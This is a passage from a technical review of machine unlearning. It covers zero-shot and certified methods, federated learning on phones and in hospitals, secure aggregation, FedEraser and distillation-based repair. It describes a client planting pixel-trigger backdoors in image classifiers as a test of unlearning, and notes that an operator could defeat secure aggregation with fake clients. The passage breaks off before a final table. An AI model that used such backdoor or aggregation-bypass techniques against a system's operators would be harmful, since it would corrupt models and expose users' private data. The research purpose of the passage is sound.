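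Real layers don't separate so neatly, but the projection still has a large effect. Randomly relabelling one SVHN class without retained data reduced accuracy on the other classes from 95.5 to 80.4 per cent, but only to 95.0 per cent with the projection. Projecting onto randomly chosen directions gave 59.1 per cent, worse than no projection, so the substitutes evidently carry information about the missing classes. The full method also chooses which wrong labels to assign, so as to help the retained classes as much as possible. After it removed ten CIFAR-100 classes, accuracy was 75.5 per cent on the retained classes, against 75.4 per cent for the retrained model, and 2 per cent on the forgotten classes.

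The data removed were again whole classes, which provide hundreds of images to alter, whereas a request to remove one photograph provides only that photograph. The developer could push it towards many different classes, but the substitutes would all be variations on the same picture and would probably represent the other classes badly.

### With a few retained examples but no forget set

*Synthetic Forgetting Without Access* (Song, Yang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that unlearning should not use the forget set at all. Article 17 requires erasure without undue delay, so in their view a developer must delete the data first and correct the model afterwards. Otherwise, intermediate copies made for unlearning may outlast the deletion. On this reading, methods such as JiT break the rule they are meant to satisfy. Graves and colleagues read the deadline less strictly, noting that the law allows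 up to a month. If Song and colleagues are right, a developer who deletes one photograph promptly can no longer specify what the model should forget, unless the person sends the photograph again or the developer kept a record of the batches or shards that contained it.

Their method, GFOES, therefore removes only whole classes. It assumes that the developer still has a small part of the retain set, as little as 5 per cent. A generator produces "erasure samples", images that carry the forgotten class's label but that the original model considers very unlikely to belong to it. This resembles the noise in the first zero-shot method, with an added safeguard. During the generator's training, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the samples for one epoch and measures the loss on the real retained images. The generator's loss is

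$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{L_{\max}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\min}$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the original model's loss on the erasure samples and $L_{\min}$ is the fine-tuned copy's loss on the retained images. The generator improves by making the samples more disruptive to the forgotten class or less harmful to the others. The developer then fine-tunes the real model in two phases, first at a high learning rate on erasure samples and retained images together, and then at a low rate on the retained images alone.

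A small sample of real images greatly improved both the accuracy and the speed of unlearning. With 5 per cent of the data, GFOES removed one CIFAR-10 class completely and kept 86 per cent accuracy on the rest, down from 90. A new model trained on the same 5 per cent reached 47 per cent. Gated transfer kept 55 per cent and took 14,761 seconds, compared with 10,816 for retraining and 620 for GFOES.

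Song and colleagues also tested UNSIR, the earlier method from which Chundawat and colleagues developed their noise. It too reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, and it took only 27 seconds. But a plot of the network's internal representations still showed the forgotten images as a distinct cluster, so the model could tell them apart from other images.

### A guarantee based on surrogate data

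None of these methods comes with a proof that the resulting model is close to one retrained without the forget set. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides such a proof for simple models. The developer has the forget set but no retained data, and uses a surrogate dataset in place of the retained data. The surrogate could be a public dataset that resembles the original, or new examples supplied by the person who made the request.

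The method makes one corrective step, known as a Newton step, which needs two facts about the retain set: the gradient of its loss and the curvature of its loss. The gradient comes free. At the end of training, the average gradient over all $n$ examples is zero, so the retained examples' gradients must exactly cancel those of the $m$ forgotten ones. The forget set alone therefore reveals it. The curvature is what the surrogate must provide. With $H_s$ for the average curvature over the surrogate data and $H_u$ for that over the forget set, the estimate for the retain set is

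$$\hat H_r = \frac{n H_s - m H_u}{n-m}$$

and the corrected parameters are

$$\hat w = w^* + \frac{m}{n-m}\, \hat H_r^{-1}\, \nabla L(D_u, w^*)$$

where $w^*$ stands for the trained parameters and $D_u$ for the forget set. Take the one-parameter model that learns an average from the examples 2, 6 and 4, and suppose it has trained until it reached the exact answer, 4. The gradient for the 6 is $4 - 6 = -2$, and the curvature is 1. The step is therefore $\tfrac12 \times (-2) = -1$, which gives 3, the correct average of 2 and 4. If a poor surrogate had put the curvature at 2, the step would have been half as long and the model would have ended at 3.5.

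To cover such errors, the method adds random noise to the parameters. Basaran and colleagues prove an upper limit $\Delta$ on the distance between the corrected and retrained parameters. When the surrogate and original datasets are the same size, it is

$$\Delta = \frac{2\gamma L m^2}{\alpha^3 n^2} + \lVert\nabla L(D_u, w^*)\rVert\, \frac{2mn\beta\,\mathrm{TV}}{(n\alpha - m\beta)^2}$$

Here $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $L$ are constants that describe the shape of the loss. TV is the total variation distance between the distributions behind the two datasets, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. The first term is the error that a single step would make even with the real data. The second is the cost of the surrogate, and it doubles when the distance doubles. The noise has standard deviation

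$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, this is about 4.8 times $\Delta$. A worse surrogate makes the developer add more noise, which reduces accuracy, but it does not weaken the guarantee. The guarantee is the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ condition in the form used by Sekhari and colleagues.

Measuring the distance requires the original data, so Basaran and colleagues estimate it instead. They train a second model on the surrogate and compare its predictions with the original model's, using artificial inputs generated from the original model in place of the missing ones. They acknowledge that this may weaken the guarantee. If the estimate is too low, the developer adds too little noise, and the procedure would not reveal the mistake. They also tuned the constants for each experiment instead of deriving them. The proof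 requires a strongly convex loss, so most of the experiments train a simple linear classifier, in some cases on features from an existing network.

In one test, the model was trained on handwritten digits from MNIST, and the surrogate was USPS, another set of handwritten digits. Test accuracy after removal was 91.1 per cent, compared with 91.3 when the method used the real data's curvature. In a CIFAR-10 test, accuracy on the forgotten images was 75.8 per cent, compared with 76.0 for a retrained model. Basaran and colleagues removed a random tenth of the training data in these tests, so the method can handle individual examples. But a linear classifier memorizes few individual images, and its accuracy on them would probably have been similar before the removal. The evidence that the method removed their influence therefore rests mainly on the bound, which depends on the estimated distance.

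## What a federated system holds, and which methods that rules out

The methods described so far assume a developer who once had the training data. A federated server never had it, so researchers often conclude that amnesiac and teacher–student unlearning cannot work there. Whether that is true depends on what the server, the departing client and the remaining clients each hold during a training round, after it, and a year later, when someone may ask for erasure.

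### A training round on phones

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the federated averaging system that Google built for Android phones. Phones check in with the server when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network, and the server picks a few hundred at random from perhaps tens of thousands. Each selected phone trains on examples that its apps have stored. The server combines the updates as they arrive, and abandons the round if too few phones report in time.

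The server keeps individual updates only in memory and writes nothing about the round to disk until it has combined them, partly so that an attacker inside the data centre cannot steal a log of them. It saves the shared model after each round. Phones take part anonymously. Android confirms that the phone and the app are genuine without identifying the owner, so the server has no name to attach to an update.

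During a training round, each phone has its own examples, the parameters it received and its own update. It never sees other users' data. After the round, it clears its temporary files, and Google recommends that apps delete old examples after a set period.

Random selection means that most people contribute rarely or never. Google used this system to train a next-word model with 1.4 million parameters for its keyboard, Gboard, on text from 1.5 million users. Training took 3,000 rounds, or about 500 users per round if each took part once. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later run for a Japanese model, in which 35.5 million phones were available at some point over 38 days but only 8.5 million contributed. If the owner of one of the 35.5 million phones asked for erasure, there would be about a three in four chance that the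 model had learned nothing from that phone, but a server with no record of participants could not tell whether it had.

### Secure aggregation

Even an update that the server keeps for a few seconds can reveal what someone typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a next-word model, which commonly has at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary that changes only when the training text contains that word. Anyone who sees a phone's update can therefore tell from the non-zero entries which words its owner recently typed.

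Their remedy is secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no single one. Each pair of phones agrees on a random mask, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. If $x_k$ is the update from phone $k$, the phone sends

$$y_k = x_k + \sum_{j \neq k} p_{k,j} \pmod R, \qquad p_{k,j} = -p_{j,k}$$

where $p_{k,j}$ is the mask it shares with phone $j$, and all arithmetic wraps around at $R$, as a clock does at 12.

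Suppose phones A, B and C have updates of 5, 2 and 8, and $R$ is 100. A and B share the mask 30, A and C share 45, and B and C share 12. A sends 5 + 30 + 45 = 80. B sends 2 − 30 + 12 = −16, which wraps around to 84. C sends 8 − 45 − 12 = −49, which wraps around to 51. Each number looks random by itself, but they add up to 215, which wraps around to 15, the sum of the three updates.

If a phone loses its connection before sending its number, the masks it shares with the others don't cancel. In Google's system this happens to 6 to 10 per cent of phones. Each phone therefore splits its secrets into shares and gives them to the other phones in advance, so that enough of them together can reconstruct the missing masks. But a server could then falsely report that a phone had dropped out, collect the shares and unmask an update that had arrived late. To prevent this, each phone adds a second, private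 mask, and the other phones will reveal either its shared masks or its private one, but not both.

Secure aggregation was optional in the 2019 system, and its overhead limited it to groups of a few hundred phones. By 2024, Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* described it as a guarantee that only combined results of the keyboard's updates are accessible. But Eichner, Ramage and colleagues point out in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) that a dishonest operator could get around this by filling a group with fake phones that all send zero, so that the sum is the one real person's update.

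An honest server that uses the protocol can't keep a per-client record, even if its operator wants one. It has only the total of 15, so it can't determine whether a departing client's part was 5, 2 or 8.

### Google's newer system stores encrypted training data

Daly's group describes a replacement that Google now uses for Gboard, in which phones encrypt and upload their training examples instead of computing updates. The data can be decrypted only inside trusted execution environments, processors that hide a program's memory from whoever operates the machine and prove to outsiders which program is running. Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log lists every program that may ever read its data. The keys expire after a fixed period, 30 days in one example, after which no program can read the uploads.

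Google's undated help page *Learn how Gboard gets better* still says that federated learning sends Google only what it learns from the text users type, not the text itself. That description fits the older system better than the new one, although Google cannot read the encrypted uploads.

Google's servers therefore hold both the forget set and the retain set, in encrypted form, for a few weeks. In the new system's run for Japanese, 17.8 million uploads had arrived before training started. The operator can also see which uploads each round uses, which is effectively the batch index that amnesiac unlearning needs. An approved program could in principle retrain the model without one person's upload, or run the two-teacher method.

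Google would have to prepare for this, because only programs that were on the list when a phone uploaded its data can read that data. It would also need a way to match a person's request to an upload. The privacy protections are another obstacle, because Eichner and colleagues designed the system to prevent anyone from running the same computation with and without one person's data. They treat this as an attack, since comparing the results can expose that person's contribution. Retraining after an erasure request is the same operation, so the approved program would have to allow for it when limiting how much its outputs can reveal. None of these options is available after the keys expire.

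### A few hospitals instead of millions of phones

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish cross-device federations, which connect huge numbers of phones or other devices, from cross-silo federations, which connect a few organisations such as hospitals or banks. Several of the differences matter for unlearning:

| | Phones | Organisations |
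|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Up to ten billion | Usually 2 to 100 |
| Can the server address a particular client? | No | Yes |
| Participation | Probably once per model | Possibly every round |
| Availability | A fraction at any time | Almost always |

Organisations usually run their clients in data centres and join most rounds, so *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) says an algorithm can reasonably store information about each client between rounds. Storing every client's updates would also take little space. Ten hospitals that train a ResNet-18 for 100 rounds produce 1,000 updates of about 45 MB each, or 45 GB in all. Unless the hospitals use secure aggregation, nothing technical prevents the server from keeping these updates.

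### A year later

By the time someone asks for erasure, the parties may have much less than they had during training. These are the typical holdings, leaving aside Google's newer system:

| Party | During the round | Just after it | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server for phones | Current model, masked updates | Saved model from each round | Saved models |
| Server for hospitals | Current model, each hospital's update | The updates, if it logs them | The log, if the rules allow it |
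| Departing phone | Its examples, the model, its update | Its examples | Probably none of those examples |
| Departing hospital | Its examples, the model, its update | Its examples and any log it kept | Usually its patient records |
| Remaining clients | Their own examples, the model, their updates | Their own examples | Hospitals: mostly the same data. Phones: newer data, and some phones gone |

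Opting out of federated learning can delete the forget set. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes Apple's system, in which a phone automatically deletes its stored training data when its owner opts out. This protects the owner if someone else gets hold of the phone, but it removes the only copy of the examples that on-device unlearning would need. Gboard users can also turn federated learning off and delete everything the keyboard has saved on the phone. Google's help page lists no setting that removes what a shared model has already learned.

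A client's influence on the model can remain after its data is gone. Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning*, trained an image classifier with and without one client. The model classified that client's aircraft photographs with 90 per cent accuracy when the client had taken part in training and 66 per cent when it hadn't. They also simulated 500 clients over 100 rounds, with one client leaving after round 50. The departed client's influence was still measurable at the end when all the clients had similar data, but disappeared within a few rounds when their data differed widely. So waiting for later training to overwrite a client's contribution works only in some federations, and the server can't easily tell which, because it doesn't see the data.

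Google also trains its keyboard models with differential privacy, which reduces what there is to unlearn but does not bring it to zero.

### The argument that the methods fail

The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Amnesiac and teacher–student unlearning need training data or records of individual updates.
2. A federated server has neither.
3. Therefore the server cannot run them.

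Romandini and colleagues say that the server should not, or could not, inspect a single client's update, that storing every update would take too much space, and that local datasets are private by design. They give the two-teacher method as an example of a method that "cannot be directly adapted". Balordi, Stella and colleagues (2025) describe the same obstacles in *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem*.

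The conclusion follows from the premises, but it applies only to the server. The methods fail in federated learning as a whole only if nobody else can do the unlearning, and Romandini's group lists the departing client and the remaining clients as alternatives.

The second premise is also disputed. *SoK* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2024) includes an inventory of who can access what, in which the server sees every client's update. This is true of many experimental systems and of a hospital federation without secure aggregation, but not of Gboard.

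Amnesiac unlearning subtracts stored updates, so the first premise is true of it. But each stored update covers a whole batch, and a server that trains a model across phones could do something similar with whole rounds, because the difference between two successive saved models is that round's combined update. The server would need to know which rounds the phone whose data is being removed had joined, and the phone could keep a record of them.

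Subtracting the rounds a person contributed to could work for very few people. In Google's older system, no phone could have contributed to more than 8 of the first 5,000 rounds of an English model, or 0.16 per cent. Graves and colleagues found that accuracy held up until they had subtracted about 1 per cent of batches. If the same limit applied to rounds, the server could subtract about 50 before accuracy fell. That would be enough to remove 6 phones that had each joined 8 rounds, or 50 phones that had each joined one, but millions of phones contribute to such a model. If hospitals join every round, removing one would mean subtracting the entire training run.

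The departing client could also keep the record. Eight updates to the 1.4-million-parameter model would take about 45 MB on a phone. When it leaves, the phone could send the negative of their sum, suitably weighted, as its update in an ordinary round, and secure aggregation would hide it like any other. Keeping the updates would require changing Google's software, which clears such files after each round.

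The two-teacher method needs the forget set, which the departing client holds, and part of the retain set, which the remaining clients hold. The server has neither, but the clients don't have to pool their data, because the loss is a sum of separate terms for each example. Each client could compute the terms for its own examples. The server can send every client both the competent teacher, which is the shared model, and the incompetent teacher, which is a network with random weights. The federation could then train the student by ordinary averaging.

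However, the departing client would have to keep its examples and stay for several more rounds. Jeong and colleagues also warn that under simple averaging, one client's unlearning has little effect. Among 500 clients with equal weights, its update would count for one five-hundredth of the average, so the federation would have to run many rounds or give that update extra weight. The two-teacher method therefore can't run on the server, but the lack of shared data does not rule it out for the federation.

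**Zero-shot unlearning.** The first premise is false for the strict version, which needs only the trained model and the name of a class, both of which the server has. But the method removes whole classes, and one phone's data is not normally a class. The exception is a federation in which one client has all the examples of a class, as when each phone helps train a face recognition model on its owner's face. Otherwise, the server can run the method but can't specify what to remove. Versions that also use the forget set, such as JiT, can run on the departing client's device while it still has its examples.

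The table shows what each party could do alone:

| Method | Server | Departing client | Remaining clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesiac, whole client | With a per-client record | If it saved its own updates | No |
| Amnesiac, one example | No | If it logged every local step | No |
| Two teachers | No | Lacks the other clients' data | Lack the forget set |
| Strict zero-shot | Whole classes only | Whole classes only | Whole classes only |
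| Zero-shot with forget set | No | Yes, while it has the examples | No |

### What a complete record leaves out

Even a server that has stored every client's update from every round cannot reproduce retraining, because removing one client would have changed the updates all the others sent afterwards. For example, suppose two hospitals of equal weight train the earlier one-parameter model with a step size of 0.5. Hospital A's data has the value 2 and hospital B's has the value 6. Each hospital takes one step per round, and the server averages their updates.

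| Round | A's update | B's update | Model | A's update without B | Model without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +3 | 2 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | +2 | 3 | +0.5 | 1.5 |

If B leaves and the server rebuilds the model from A's recorded updates, it gets 1 + 0 = 1, whereas retraining gives 1.5. In the original run, A sent 0 in the second round because B had already helped move the model to 2, A's own value. Without B, A would have sent 0.5, which isn't in any log because A never computed it.

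Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2022), in *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation*, write the general case for $N$ clients with equal weights. They treat the departed client $k$ as if it had sent zero in every round:

$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{final}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \Delta_t^k + \sum_t \varepsilon_t$$

The server can calculate the first two terms from its record. The last term corrects for how removing the client would have changed the other clients' later updates, and it grows with the number of rounds since the removed client first took part. Wu and colleagues know of no way to calculate it without retraining on the original data, which the clients may have deleted.

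A per-client record is also too coarse for removing one example. In each round, client $k$ takes $m$ local steps and sends only their sum:

$$\Delta_t^k = -\eta\sum_{s=1}^{m}\nabla L(\theta_{t,s}^k; B_{t,s}^k)$$

A hospital with 5,000 scans and batches of 50 takes 100 steps to go through its data once. One patient's scan is in one of those steps, but the server receives only the sum of the updates from all 100. Subtracting that sum would also remove the contributions of the other 4,999 scans. Only the hospital could separate the steps, by keeping its own amnesiac log. For a ResNet-18 trained over 100 rounds, the log would take up about 450 GB, and subtracting the logged updates that included the scan would still leave later updates uncorrected.

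### The case against keeping the records

Romandini's group and Jeong's group both object that a complete record would need too much storage. This objection is weak for small models. Gboard's next-word model would have produced about 1.5 million updates of 5.6 MB each, or 8.4 terabytes, which a large company could easily store. For a model with seven billion parameters, the same number of updates would take up 42,000 terabytes.

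Privacy is the stronger objection, at least for phones. Eichner and colleagues list logging individual updates among the things a dishonest provider might do, because the log would reveal a great deal about each participant. A per-client record is such a log, and it is useful for unlearning only if it also links each update to its client. The server would have to give up secure aggregation for everyone to help the few who later ask for removal. Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* that secure aggregation must stay on even during unlearning.

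Removing the names from the record would protect people better but make it useless for unlearning. In the evaluation and tuning tasks that Paulik and colleagues mainly describe, Apple's server strips everything that identifies a user or device from the phones' results before storing them in a central database, and it regularly deletes the results of old tasks. Nobody could search that database for one departed person's contributions.

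The stored updates may also be subject to erasure. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and an update that lists the words a known user typed seems to fit that definition. Under the EDPB's test, one person's update would probably be harder to call anonymous than a model averaged over millions of people. If stored updates count as personal data, someone who leaves could demand the deletion of their updates as well as their influence on the model. The server could meet both demands by subtracting the updates from the model and then deleting them, within the month that the law normally allows.

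Keeping everyone's updates until then is harder to justify. The GDPR lets organisations keep identifiable data only for as long as their purpose requires, and a possible future erasure request is an odd reason to keep more of it. A phone federation probably has no duty to create such a record either, since the CNIL does not require controllers that cannot identify people to keep data for later requests. This reasoning is based on general rules, not on a regulator's ruling about stored updates.

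The case against keeping a log is weaker for hospitals. They know one another, can agree in a contract on who may read the log and when to delete it, and may need it to trace a faulty or malicious contribution. An update computed from thousands of patients usually reveals less about each patient than a phone's update reveals about its owner, though it may still reveal something. A federation of hospitals might lawfully keep a log for a limited time if it has a legal basis and protects the log properly.

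### Where the claim holds

These methods fail for a server that coordinates millions of phones with secure aggregation. Such a server cannot subtract one client's updates or run the two-teacher method, and strict zero-shot unlearning lets it remove only classes. Some of them can still work in a hospital federation that logs updates, with clients that still have their data and are willing to help, or in Google's newer system before the keys expire.

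In a hospital federation, the server can keep a record of each client's updates, but the person requesting erasure is usually a patient, whose data are a tiny part of each update. The record would let the server remove the hospital's entire contribution, even though the hospital may not have asked to leave. On phones, the client is usually one person, so a per-client record would match an erasure request well, but the server has good reasons not to keep one.

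## Keeping every client's updates: FedEraser and subtraction repaired by distillation

A federation of hospitals can let its server log every client's updates, but the log alone cannot reproduce retraining. FedEraser therefore has the remaining clients train again briefly, with the log as a guide. Wu and colleagues' method subtracts the departed client's updates from the model and then repairs it on the server, without help from the clients.

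### FedEraser: new directions, old lengths

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, introduced FedEraser, which *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2023) describes as arguably the start of research on the subject. During training, the server stores the clients' updates at regular intervals, such as every second round. When a client leaves, the server goes back to the initial model, which that client never influenced, and works forward through the stored rounds. Each one has four steps:

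1. The remaining clients download the rebuilt model, train it on their own data for part of the usual time, and send back new updates.
2. The server rescales each new update to the length of the same client's stored update from that round.
3. The server averages the rescaled updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples.
4. The server adds the average to the model, which becomes the starting point for the next stored round.

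If $\Delta_t^k$ is the stored update of client $k$ and $\hat\Delta_t^k$ the new one, the rescaled update is

$$\tilde\Delta_t^k = \lVert \Delta_t^k \rVert \, \frac{\hat\Delta_t^k}{\lVert \hat\Delta_t^k \rVert}$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and a client's stored update is (3, 4), which has length 5. After brief training on the rebuilt model, the client sends (1.6, 1.2), which has length 2. The server stretches this to length 5 and uses (4, 3). Liu and colleagues reason that an update's direction shows where the parameters should go and its length shows how far. A little training is enough to find the direction, and the server takes the length from the stored update. The first stored round needs no new training, because the clients calculated those updates from the untouched initial model.

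With updates stored every second round and half the usual local training, the remaining clients should do a quarter of the work of full retraining. Communication falls only by half because it depends on the number of rounds. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024), which applies a similar method to search rankings, also finds that communication depends on the number of rounds, so storing updates every tenth round, for example, would cut the messages tenfold. Removing a client that joined late takes less work because, as Romandini and colleagues describe FedEraser, the server has to redo only the rounds since that client joined.

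The published formula for the third step also divides the average by the number of remaining clients. With 20 clients, one of them removed, this would make every update 19 times too small. It is probably a misprint, since Liu and colleagues describe the step as an ordinary weighted average.

In the second step, the server uses only the length of each stored update. FedEraser is therefore a shortened retraining that takes its step sizes from the original run. It never uses the departed client's updates, so the server can delete them as soon as the client leaves.

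The borrowed lengths still carry some of the departed client's influence. In the earlier example of hospitals A (value 2) and B (value 6), A's second stored update is zero, so if B leaves after two rounds, FedEraser ends at 1, while retraining gives 1.5. After ten rounds, FedEraser would end at about 2.33 and retraining at 2.0. A's stored updates stay long because B kept pulling the model away from 2, so the rebuilt model keeps stepping back and forth across 2. But the new directions remove most of the error, since replaying A's ten stored updates unchanged would give −6.0.

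*Efficient Federated Unlearning with Adaptive Differential Privacy Preservation* (2024) changes the rule to account for the old update's direction too. It multiplies the rescaled update by the cosine of the angle between the old and new updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the two-parameter example the cosine is 0.96, so the server would use (3.84, 2.88). This version therefore needs the whole stored update.

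### How close FedEraser came to retraining

Liu and colleagues simulated 20 clients on four datasets: Adult (census records), Purchase (shopping records), MNIST and CIFAR-10. They stored every second round and halved the local training. The table gives the time each method took and the accuracy on test data:

| Dataset | Retraining, seconds | FedEraser, seconds | Speed-up | FedEraser's accuracy, per cent | Points below retraining |
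|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 169 | 49.7 | 3.4 | 85.3 | 0.8 |
| MNIST | 1,080 | 223 | 4.8 | 98.6 | 0.5 |
| Purchase | 375 | 92.1 | 4.1 | 94.3 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,010 | 751 | 4.0 | 56.2 | 0.5 |

The FedEraser paper also tested replaying the stored updates without any new training, which took less than a second. On CIFAR-10 this gave 40.8 per cent accuracy. On Adult, the average angle between the last layers of the replayed and retrained models was 10.6 degrees, compared with 4.0 degrees for FedEraser.

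FedEraser also matched retraining fairly well on the departed client's data, with 55.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 57.7 for the retrained model. A membership inference attack's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.951 on the original CIFAR-10 model to 0.629 on FedEraser's, slightly below its score on the retrained model. However, Liu and colleagues trained the attack on the original model's outputs, so it might miss traces that look different in a rebuilt model.

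*Lethe* (2026), a benchmark of federated unlearning on medical images, used a stricter attack calibrated against retrained models. On blood cell images, the attack scored 0.557 against FedEraser, where 0.5 would mean no detectable trace. On three other datasets, it scored between 0.480 and 0.498.

Liu and colleagues suggest that storing updates less often leaves more of the departed client's influence in the model. Their evidence is that accuracy on that client's data rose as the storage interval grew from 1 round to 10. On Purchase, it rose from 81.3 to 93.7 per cent. But accuracy on test data, which no client had trained on, rose almost as much, from 80.1 to 92.1 per cent, so the model had probably become better at the task in general.

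Some of their other figures are hard to reconcile. FedEraser's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.2 per cent with 20 clients in the main experiment, but in a test that varied the number of clients, it was 32.4 per cent with 5 clients and lower with 25. The close match with retraining may therefore depend on settings that Liu and colleagues do not describe.

### The remaining clients must still have their data

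FedEraser works only if the remaining clients are reachable, willing to train again, and still have their original training data. Wu and colleagues object that devices with little storage may delete their data at any time after training, so such methods "may also only work in theory". This objection is strong for phones but weaker for hospitals, most of which keep their records for years. However, if one hospital left, every other hospital would have to repeat about a quarter of its original training.

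*FedRecover* (2022), a method for removing malicious clients, has the server estimate the new updates instead of asking for them. If $\theta_t$ is the model the clients received in round $t$ of the original run and $\theta'_t$ is the rebuilt model, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_t^k = \Delta_t^k + H_t^k(\theta'_t - \theta_t)$$

where $H_t^k$ describes how client $k$'s update changes when the model changes. The server works this out from earlier rounds in the log. In the two-hospital example, A sent +1 when the model was at 0 and 0 when it was at 2, so A's update falls by 0.5 for each unit the model rises. In the second round the rebuilt model is at 1 instead of 2. The server therefore estimates A's update as 0 + 0.5, which is exactly what A would have sent, and the model ends at 1.5, as in retraining.

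The estimate is perfect here because the loss has the same curvature everywhere. The curvature of a neural network's loss varies, and the server sees only a few past differences across millions of parameters. Romandini and colleagues describe a safeguard in which the server asks the client for the exact update when an estimated one is suspiciously large. The method therefore still depends on clients, though less than before. It also needs the full stored updates, not just their lengths.

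### Subtracting a client: the rule and its missing term

Wu and colleagues wanted a method that would work even if no client ever answered again. Suppose $N$ clients with equal weights take part in every round. The final model is the initial one plus the average update from each round:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_0 + \sum_t \Delta_t, \qquad \Delta_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_t^i$$

There are two ways to take client $k$ out of a round's average. The server can average over the other $N-1$ clients, which gives

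$$\Delta'_t = \frac{N}{N-1}\,\Delta_t - \frac{1}{N-1}\,\Delta_t^k$$

or it can keep dividing by $N$ and treat client $k$ as if it had sent zero:

$$\Delta'_t = \Delta_t - \frac{1}{N}\,\Delta_t^k$$

Wu and colleagues set client $k$'s updates to zero and still average over all $N$ clients. Averaging over $N-1$ may seem more natural, since retraining would involve only the remaining clients, but it would multiply the whole round by $N/(N-1)$ even if client $k$ had contributed almost nothing. With ten clients, every update would become 11 per cent larger. If the departed client had sent only zeros, the right result after long training would be much like the existing model, but averaging over $N-1$ would move the model 11 per cent further from its starting point than training did. Summing over all rounds with the client's updates set to zero gives the rule stated earlier, which takes the final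 model, subtracts $1/N$ of everything the client sent, and adds an unknown correction for the change in the other clients' updates. The server omits this correction.

The two-hospital example shows how much that omission can matter, and how the two ways of averaging compare:

| Rounds of training | Trained model | Averaging over $N-1$ | Setting B to zero | Retraining without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
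| 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 4.0 | −6.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 |

After two rounds, averaging over $N-1$ clients gives a model closer to the retrained one. After ten, setting B's updates to zero does, but the result is still further from the retrained model than the original model was. As with repeated epochs on a single machine, the server removes B's upward updates but leaves A's downward ones.

In *Memory-Efficient Distributed Unlearning*, Lang, Helvits and Shlezinger (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, the distance between the subtracted model and the retrained one stays finite however long training lasts, provided the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The distance does not shrink to zero. Their experiments used 25 clients and averaged over those that remained after the removal. Accuracy was about 11 per cent lower than after retraining on MNIST and more than 20 per cent lower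 on CIFAR-10.

### Repairing the model with its own predecessor

Wu and colleagues repair the damage with distillation, using the original global model as the teacher and the subtracted model as the student. The server runs both on unlabelled data that belong to none of the clients, and trains the student to match the teacher's output probabilities.

This method combines amnesiac subtraction with teacher–student training. The subtraction is supposed to do all the forgetting, and the teacher is used only to repair the damage the subtraction causes, whereas in the two-teacher method an incompetent teacher causes the forgetting.

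Wu and colleagues distil at a high temperature, which raises the probabilities of the teacher's less likely answers. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at a temperature of 1, but 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at a temperature of 4. The student therefore learns more about how the teacher ranks the wrong answers. After distillation, the server resets the temperature to 1. If clients are available, the federation can also continue ordinary training without the departed client.

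The method doesn't need the clients' data, but it does need a substitute, often called proxy data. In the experiments, the proxy data came from the same datasets as the clients' data and was as large as one client's share. When the clients are hospitals, it may be hard to get thousands of similar scans from elsewhere.

### The backdoor test

To check whether the client's influence was gone, Wu and colleagues had the client plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer whenever the input contains a particular trigger. The client added a small pattern of pixels to some of its images and mislabelled them, labelling a marked "1" as a "9", a marked truck as a car, and a marked stop sign as a 120 km/h speed limit. Nobody else's data contained the pattern, so if the trigger still works after unlearning, some of the client's influence must remain.

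They used ten clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and five for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes. Each cell gives the accuracy on normal test images, followed by the share of marked images on which the attack succeeded, both in per cent:

| Stage | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.0 / 99.7 | 80.8 / 99.4 | 93.0 / 100 |
| After subtraction | 52.2 / 0 | 10.0 / 0 | 3.9 / 0 |
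| After distillation | 97.7 / 0 | 78.8 / 6.4 | 92.1 / 0 |
| After further training by the other clients | 98.5 / 0 | 81.4 / 7.3 | 94.0 / 0 |
| Retrained model | 98.2 / 0 | 79.5 / 7.0 | 92.7 / 0 |

The 6 to 7 per cent on CIFAR-10 does not indicate a surviving backdoor, because even the retrained model misclassifies some trucks as cars, and the test counts those errors as successful attacks. After distillation, the model is within a percentage point of the retrained one on both measures for all three datasets.

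The zeros after subtraction are much weaker evidence, because a model that can no longer recognize trucks or stop signs can't carry out the attack either. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10 per cent, the same as guessing among ten classes, and on GTSRB it was barely better than chance. Wu and colleagues also found that the subtracted MNIST model was slightly less accurate when the federation had trained for longer, which fits the growing error in the two-hospital example.

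The same group extended the experiments in a later paper, Wu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, which adds other networks and two sets of written reviews. It also tests simpler alternatives. These are some of the results with ten clients, in the same format:

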